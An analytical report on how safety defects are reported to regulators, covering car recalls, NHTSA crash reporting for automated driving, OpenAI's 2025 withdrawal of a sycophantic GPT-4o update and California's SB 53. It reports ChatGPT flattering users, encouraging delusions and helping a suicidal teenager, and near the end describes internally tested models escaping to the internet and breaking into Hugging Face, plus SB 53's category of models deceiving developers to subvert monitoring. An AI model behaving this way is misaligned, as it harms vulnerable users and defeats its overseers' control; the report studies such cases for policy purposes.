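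Because failing to report a defect was not itself a crime, prosecutors accused GM of scheming to conceal the defect from NHTSA and of defrauding consumers. The accusations rested partly on its dealers' sale of about 800 used cars with the faulty switch, under a certificate stating that GM had checked their ignitions. Prosecutors could build this case because GM had made false assurances, and a company that had kept quiet would have been harder to prosecute.

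Estimates of the deaths differ widely. GM first acknowledged 13 and later 15. The compensation fund it set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million, as CNNMoney (2015) reported. The fund received 4,343 claims and rejected 91% of them, according to Fortune (2015).

The figure of 124 counts death claims that qualified for payment and does not establish that the switch caused each death. Autoblog (2015) noted that the fund made no technical evaluation and that 61% of the accepted claims involved another possible factor, such as a drunk or unbelted driver. However, GM's count is probably too low because it covered only crashes in which the switch may have kept a front airbag from opening. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety objected that treating the fault as an airbag defect limited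 the number of victims counted, since a stall could cause a crash by itself.

### Ford's camera recall and whistleblowers

Late defect reporting continued after the GM case. Between February and April 2020, Ford found warranty claims about faulty rearview cameras, and a company committee considered the problem in May. NHTSA contacted Ford in July about complaints the agency had received, and Ford announced a recall on September 23, according to agency documents cited by Fortune (2024). Ford added about 24,000 vehicles in two later recalls. NHTSA concluded that the company had acted too slowly and had supplied inaccurate or incomplete information.

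In November 2024 Ford agreed to a penalty of $165 million, the second largest in NHTSA's history after that of the airbag maker Takata. Ford had to pay $65 million immediately and spend $45 million on work the order required, including better systems for analyzing safety data. NHTSA deferred the other $55 million. Ford also had to review every recall of the previous three years and accept an outside monitor. Ford's delay was far shorter than GM's, and its penalty was nearly five times as large as GM's civil penalty. But Ford had received the warranty claims months before the recall, and NHTSA contacted the company because of owners' complaints.

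Employees can sometimes tell NHTSA what a company's reports leave out. In December 2015 Congress allowed the agency to pay whistleblowers from carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In November 2021 the agency made its first award, of more than $24 million, to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported problems with engine recalls at Hyundai and Kia. NHTSA issued final rules for the program in December 2024.

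A GM employee could have told NHTSA about the new plunger in 2006 or the salvage-yard tests in 2012. An informant in 2007 would have had less to add, because NHTSA already had the trooper's report in its files.

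## Crash reports and software recalls for automated driving

The recall law that applied to the Pinto's fuel tank and the Cobalt's ignition switch also applies to software that drives a car. NHTSA treats such software as motor vehicle equipment, so a company that finds a safety defect in its software must report and remedy the defect, just as it would for a faulty brake. Since 2021 the agency has also required companies to report certain crashes, whether or not they think the software was at fault.

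### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01*, issued on June 29, 2021, requires crash reports. Quarterly early-warning data were of little use for this purpose. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the data did not identify vehicles with driving software, arrived too late for a crash investigation, and included a death only if someone had already made a claim or alleged a defect.

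NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). The order applies only to the companies named in it, and by 2026 there were 106.

The order covers two kinds of system. Driver assistance, or Level 2 on the industry's scale, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must keep watching the road. Tesla's Autopilot is an example. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis use one.

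A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. This stops a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before the impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving system |
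|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to a hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | 5 calendar days |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle crashed alone or hit something | No report | 15th of the next month |
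| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company has notice of the crash. Notice includes a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint, even if the company has not verified it. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

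The first version of NHTSA's Standing General Order was stricter. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) describes a one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes and a required update on the tenth day. An amendment in August 2021 changed nothing of substance. The next amendment, effective in May 2023, gave companies five days to report less serious crashes, according to Walters and Watkins' *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023).

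The 2025 version dropped the one-day report and the ten-day update. Companies had complained that they needed staff on call every weekend, and NHTSA conceded that it often did not follow up for several days. Companies now update a report only when they learn something new about certain items, such as injuries or the account of the crash. They no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away, or the most minor robotaxi collisions.

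### A crash or a finding

Ford had no defect to report as long as its recall office kept voting against a recall of the Pinto. Under the General Order, such votes would make no difference, because a company's duty to report begins when it hears of a crash. The company also admits nothing by filing a report.

Many of the reports concern crashes that the software did not cause, so NHTSA has to work out which of the 9,574 reports and updates it expects each year point to a defect. The order also misses dangerous failures that do not end in a collision.

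### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

Cruise, a GM subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her and stopped. The car wrongly classified the crash as a side impact (Fortune, 2024) and did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

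In January 2024, Cruise published the findings of an outside review and acknowledged that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials the day after it happened. Those employees included the people who briefed the officials. According to the review, they planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", and they expected questions to follow.

NHTSA did not see the dragging at the meeting because that part of the video failed to play, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Later that day they gave the agency a copy of the full video and filed the one-day report. The form was meant to include "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's account ended when the car first stopped. The ten-day report, filed on October 11, also left out the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on November 3.

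California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permits, also met with the company on October 3. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the video it saw ended at the first stop and that Cruise disclosed no further movement. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, which a spokesperson identified to CalMatters (2023) as NHTSA. The DMV asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits, effective immediately (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

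Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. About a month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, as Newsday reported.

### How the omission came out

The omission came to light because the car had recorded the whole event, NHTSA had a copy of the video within a day, and NHTSA talked to another regulator that had seen a shorter version. Cruise wrote the crash report and left out the dragging. The General Order required only a written account, and Cruise supplied the video separately. If Cruise had sent only the form, NHTSA might have known no more than the DMV did.

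But the report made the omission punishable. A company that stays silent about a defect can argue that it never concluded there was one. Cruise had a fixed deadline to answer a specific question about what happened after the crash, and its answer left out the worst part. Prosecutors in the GM case had no such document.

Three settlements followed:

- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA. For at least two years it also had to report regularly on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. Its review of earlier crash reports had found four more that needed further detail.
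- In November 2024 it agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 for giving NHTSA a false record, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and set up a compliance program.
- It paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* noted.

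The two incomplete reports went uncorrected for 31 and 23 days. At the daily rate in the 2025 order, the maximum penalty for 54 days of violations would be about $1.5 million, close to what Cruise paid, though NHTSA did not explain in the consent order how it chose the amount. The suspension must have cost the company far more than all three payments.

The settlements make Cruise's intent to deceive look clearer than it is. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which conducted the review, found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators (quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). But the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for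 a charge that included an intent to impede or influence the federal investigation. Cruise had handed over the full video, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging from NHTSA, but its omission of the dragging from two written reports is just as hard to explain as an oversight.

The 2025 amendment would make part of this case weaker today. Cruise's second omission was in the ten-day report, which is no longer required. Companies must now update their account of a crash when they receive new information, but Cruise had known about the dragging from the start. The order still requires companies to correct errors they discover.

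### Tesla's recall and the check on its remedy

A recall by software update begins like any other, with a defect report and a notice to owners. The company then sends the new software over a wireless connection, so owners don't have to visit a dealer. A NHTSA notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), makes clear that the recall rules apply however the company delivers the correction.

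Tesla's recall of December 2023, one of the largest of this kind, covered about two million cars, nearly all that Tesla had sold in the United States. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. The defect was that the controls on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers within a lane, might not be enough to keep drivers from misusing it, for instance by not watching the road. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall anyway, much as Ford had in 1978.

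The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from highways, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Tesla could install it on most of the cars within weeks, whereas Pinto owners had waited at least three months for parts.

Fast installation does not show that a remedy works. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a company's remedy is adequate. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and the agency soon listed 20 such crashes. Its early tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Part of the remedy required drivers to opt in, and they could easily reverse that part.

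Nobody expected the update to prevent every crash, so twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that it failed. To judge its effect, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates for similar cars before and after the update, per mile driven with Autosteer on, but the crash reports do not include mileage. Tesla still had to report crashes after the recall, so the agency learned of crashes in repaired cars within months. NHTSA had no comparable reports for the Pinto after 1978.

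An update meant to change driver behavior is also harder to check than a plastic shield. A mechanic can see whether a shield is in place, and a crash test can show whether it protects the fuel tank. A warning works only if drivers respond to it, and they may learn to ignore it.

### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus with its stop arm extended. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In Austin, Texas, school bus cameras had been recording the same behavior, and by late November the school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. The district said a child was still in the road during one of them.

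Waymo updated the software across its fleet by the middle of November, and on December 5 it announced that it would file a recall, which covered about 3,000 vehicles. For a company that operates its own cars, it is natural to make the repair before filing the notice, and safer than waiting for the paperwork. Waymo had no outside owners to warn, so the notice mainly served to put the fault and the remedy on the public record, where others could check them.

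The Austin district did check, and it recorded more violations after the update. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own inquiry. The district could test the remedy because it had its own cameras on the buses, but few outsiders have a comparable way to test a fix to any AI product.

The General Order played almost no part in this because none of the robotaxis hit anything, so none of the incidents was a reportable crash. Waymo had to tell NHTSA only if it concluded that the software had a safety defect, and Ford was in the same position in 1970. The first public evidence came from a bystander and a school district.

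NHTSA considered this kind of gap in 2026, when some commenters asked it to collect reports of near misses. The agency declined because of the extra burden on companies. That concern is reasonable, since a robotaxi might record thousands of abrupt stops for every real hazard. But a narrower rule could cover a short list of events that are dangerous even when nobody is hurt, such as passing a stopped school bus.

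### What the crash data leave out

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month and warns on its web page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that they cannot show which company's cars are safest. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far they travel, so a company with 100 crashes may be safer than one with 10. NHTSA says the order is meant to find possible defects rather than to rank companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. The Cruise settlement, for example, required mileage by zip code.

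Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. Robotaxi operators watch their fleets closely. Carmakers sell vehicles with driver assistance to the public, and some learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. Tesla collects more data than most, but it mainly received data from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. When NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation, it noted that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes.

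In its comments to the agency, Consumer Reports (2026) cited an NTSB investigation of Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when NTSB investigators called after a month. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up that program to transmit crash information.

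A company has no duty to report a crash it never learns about, so the order gives it a reason not to look for crashes. Consumer Reports proposed requiring companies that can monitor their vehicles to identify and report their crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, answering that the definition already covers information from any source. That answer does not address the objection about companies that have no information because they chose not to collect it.

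The published accounts can also be incomplete, because a company may claim that three items are confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions the software was designed for, and the narrative. These items are the most likely to show whether the software was at fault. NHTSA withholds them until its chief counsel has ruled on the claim. Consumer Reports argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret. The agency replied that the law forbids it to release confidential business information, and that it has limited what companies may claim as confidential.

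NHTSA receives the full text, so the redactions do not stop it from finding a defect. But they make it harder for outsiders to spot a defect the agency has missed, as a state trooper did in the Cobalt case.

### Objections to the burden

NHTSA estimates that the order requires 19,208 hours of work a year from companies, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The agency assumes two hours for each report and values the total at about $2.4 million. That averages roughly $22,000 for each of 110 companies.

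The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers, objected that this counts only the reports companies file, when they must also review every other crash they hear about to decide whether it qualifies. Carmakers already submit about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year under the early-warning rules. About half of new cars now offer some form of Level 2 steering, so companies will have more and more crashes to review.

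The Alliance has a point, and NHTSA does not address it by answering that its figures are industry averages. But the missing cost is probably modest. If each of those 18,000 claims took an extra half hour to check, that would add 9,000 hours, or about $1.1 million a year at NHTSA's wage rates.

The Alliance asked NHTSA to end reporting for driver assistance, arguing that the driver remains responsible and the agency has other sources. It also wanted to count a crash only if the system had been on within the five seconds before it, instead of 30. NHTSA refused both requests, writing that reports on driver assistance had informed many of its investigations and that 30 seconds allows for confusion while a driver takes back control. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle agencies, supported keeping the order and noted in a draft of its comments that no other federal mechanism of this kind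 was operating.

Carmakers would accept a national database if it replaced separate reporting to states and cities. A single form would save work, but the Cruise case shows a drawback of ending separate reports to states. A state agency, California's DMV, took Cruise's driverless cars off the road, and it could compare what Cruise had shown it with what NHTSA had seen.

### The position in December 2026

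NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the General Order unchanged. The current version lasts until April 2028, and the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would be harder to change or drop than an order. The Alliance also wants a formal rulemaking, in which companies could challenge the details.

In June the agency withdrew a separate proposal called AV STEP. Companies that joined would have accepted extra reporting and public disclosure in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

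Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government has begun work on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. If a standard required a robotaxi to stop for a school bus, driving past one would be a noncompliance, and nobody would have to prove a defect. For now, NHTSA relies partly on public pressure. In July, its head said that companies must quickly deal with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026).

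In September NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance equipment that owners add to their own cars. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported that cars using the company's openpilot software had hit stopped vehicles in five crashes, killing three people and injuring 11. The General Order names comma.ai, so the company has the same reporting duties as a large carmaker. In November, federal filings showed three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or its more advanced Full Self-Driving system was reportedly engaged. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records.

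Bills introduced in Congress would change the reporting rules. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require developers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their system is safe enough for the road, and would allow many more vehicles to be exempted from existing standards. Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Safety Data Act would write crash reporting into law and add the mileage data that the General Order leaves out.

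## OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025

NHTSA can order a recall of faulty driving software, but in April 2025 no American regulator had similar powers over chatbots. OpenAI nevertheless withdrew a ChatGPT update that month, within days of releasing it. The withdrawal was much like a voluntary recall, because the company admitted a fault, replaced the product and publicly explained what had gone wrong.

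The fault was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25. Users soon complained of absurd praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to VentureBeat (2025), users also found that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

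By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. The rollback to an earlier version began on Monday and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

### How the training produced flattery

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on April 29 and blamed the problem on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin". He welcomed the company's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to the report engineers write after a service outage (Willison, 2025).

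The second account describes how OpenAI trains its updates. The company first trains a model that has already learned from a large body of text on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, the training system scores the answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

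A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and adding a signal based on their ratings weakens the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10%, the frank answer wins by 0.68 to 0.63. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.64, even though the frank one still scores higher on the main signal.

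OpenAI believed something like this had happened, because its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy. The buttons were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic.

### Why OpenAI released it

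OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Users preferred the version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Because the test measured how much people liked the answers, it was poorly suited to detecting a model that was too eager to please.

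The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. The release process had no test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

OpenAI has experts talk to each new model before launch, and the only warning about this one came from some of them, who reported that it "felt" slightly off. The company chose the favorable numbers over their impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call". Like Ford's screening of field reports, OpenAI's process gave most weight to what the company could count.

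OpenAI then promised that problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These promises were sensible, but they concerned the company's own procedures, which no regulator was checking.

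### What OpenAI knew, and when

Accounts differ on whether sycophancy was a known failure before the release. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged it and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Either way, OpenAI had evidence before launch that something was wrong, and it acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

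A duty like the one in the 1966 Act would probably not have applied before the release, because there is no sign that anyone had concluded the flattery was a safety defect. By Sunday, April 27, the company had clearly accepted that the model was faulty. If Part 573's five working days had started then, a defect report would have been due on Friday, May 2, the day OpenAI published its second account.

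OpenAI was also much more candid in that account than Ford was in its 1978 defect report, since it described the testers' doubts and the decision to override them. But OpenAI did not estimate in either account how many people the update had harmed, or advise users who might have acted on the model's flattery.

The updated model's flattery appeared in ordinary use and drew complaints at once, as the Pinto's sticking throttle had. OpenAI also had an earlier version ready to restore.

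### The complaints that the rollback did not resolve

OpenAI restored an update from late March that staff called GG. The company described it as more balanced, but it was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in math, science and coding.

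The April update was in general use for only about four days, so it cannot explain complaints that began earlier or continued afterward. In March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. These may have read more like praise than complaints, but Altman asked colleagues to look into them. That month a woman complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown", according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. In May, after the rollback, a New York accountant who had come to believe he lived in a simulation asked ChatGPT whether he could fly from a tall building if he believed it completely, and ChatGPT assured him that he would not fall.

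Excessive agreement may worsen a separate problem, the failure to protect people at risk of suicide. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical help with a method. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

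Nobody knows how often ChatGPT caused such harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. After releasing GPT-5 in August, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Many of them might have been ill anyway. Gruber (2025) similarly objected that an earlier article by Hill showed ChatGPT feeding a man's delusions but gave no evidence that it had caused them.

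OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more. Better evidence would come from giving similar people more and less agreeable versions and tracking their health. OpenAI's A/B tests already compared versions this way, but they measured satisfaction and use rather than health.

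Making ChatGPT safer hurt it commercially. Experts found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. Some users complained that it was cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily use 5% by the end of the year.

### The lawsuits

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company, alleging that OpenAI and Altman had ignored internal and external safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). Florida makes consumer-protection and product-liability claims, including failure to warn users about risks of self-harm and violence, according to State AG Report. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states had also begun investigating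 OpenAI, which said it was cooperating.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main allegation as false claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

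Four people also sued OpenAI privately that day with help from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already brought a dozen such cases. Texas sued later in the month, according to Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026).

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also wants rules that apply to the whole industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for purposes such as learning, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. These figures are reassuring about most teenagers but are weak evidence about the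 few who talk to it for hours.

The states' main claim depends on what OpenAI said about its product, just as the criminal case against GM depended on what GM said about its cars. Florida's product-liability claim could have wider effects, because a court might have to decide whether a chatbot's behavior can be a defect.

### Why the defect is hard to define

OpenAI could trace the fault in HH only to a combination of training changes, none of which had looked harmful alone, whereas an investigator could identify the bolt that pierced a Pinto's tank.

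The behavior also varies with the conversation. The same model may recommend a crisis line in one reply and give dangerous help many messages later, so testing it with single questions can miss the fault. The harm depends on the user too, since praise that amuses one person may confirm another's delusion. Someone reading the chat may not be able to tell which is happening.

The D.C. Circuit's Wheels test is a partial answer, because it counts failures in foreseeable use even if no engineering fault is found. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, so a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some of its users will be.

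Someone would still have to define a failure and count it. The court accepted a failure rate of about one wheel in 540 as significant. A useful rate for ChatGPT would count harmful replies. OpenAI's 0.07%, or about one user in 1,400, instead counts users who showed signs of illness, and ChatGPT may have answered many of them well.

A regulator could avoid some of the argument by setting a standard test, with a fixed set of long and short conversations and a limit on harmful replies. A model that exceeded the limit would be noncompliant. But developers might train their models to pass the test, and it could still miss other dangerous conversations, just as Standard 301's frontal crash test missed the danger of the Pinto's fuel tank.

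### Who could have seen the pattern

Several groups held part of the evidence in the spring of 2025.

| Who | Data | What the data could show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert testers | Conversations before release | Flattery, but only as an impression |
| OpenAI's product team | Ratings and return visits | Whether users liked a version |
| OpenAI's leaders and the FTC | Emails and complaints | Individual cases |
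| Users and reporters | Their own chats, public posts and interviews | Obvious flattery and some serious cases |
| OpenAI's investigations team | Conversation records | How often users were in distress, and how ChatGPT replied |

Only the conversation records could show how common the problem was. OpenAI's investigators were searching them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. The company had reasons to look for these too, since its own August 2024 report on GPT-4o described testers telling the model things like "This is our last day together" (quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots*, 2026).

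OpenAI has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Such searches reduce users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users sued the company in September 2026, alleging that outside contractors had reviewed millions of conversations without consent. A rule requiring counts of harmful replies would reveal less to the government than one requiring transcripts, but the developer would still have to examine private chats to produce the counts.

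### Reporting duties then and now

No US law appears to have required OpenAI to report the April fault. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, was not enacted until October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how its maker advertises it, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, as *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out.

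From July 1, 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports. A person injured by a violation of the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

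These reports would not have revealed the problems with the April update, since they don't cover flattery or delusions. They are also a weak measure of suicide risk, because a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger or that the chatbot has become better at recognizing them. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have added two useful counts: how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. It would also have required outside audits, but the final law includes none of these requirements.

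In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). From July 1, 2027, operators that allow children to use their chatbots must take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). They must also give outsiders a way to report child-safety incidents, but the reports go to the operator. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The law also requires independent audits. The state attorney general can obtain an audit report for cause but must keep it confidential.

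SB 53, California's incident-reporting law for the most powerful models, covers much more serious events than flattery. Adam's Law comes closer to the April fault because it requires a risk assessment before an operator releases a "substantially modified" chatbot. An update counts as a substantial modification if it "materially changes" the chatbot's "functionality or performance". The operator has to decide before release whether an update meets that test, and OpenAI had expected the April update to be "fairly subtle".

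## California's incident-reporting law and the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the intrusion, but California's emergency office said that SB 53 had not required a report.

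### Which developers and incidents SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's collection of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law covers a model from the start of training, even if the developer never releases it.

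Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

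A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorization, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

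Only the deception category covers near misses. It also depends the most on the developer's judgment. Someone at the company has to decide that a model's behavior was deceptive and that it demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe, and both are much harder for an outsider to confirm than an injury.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already fits one of the four categories, so it does not create a general duty to report near misses.

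A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. NHTSA's General Order, by contrast, requires companies to correct errors in their crash reports.

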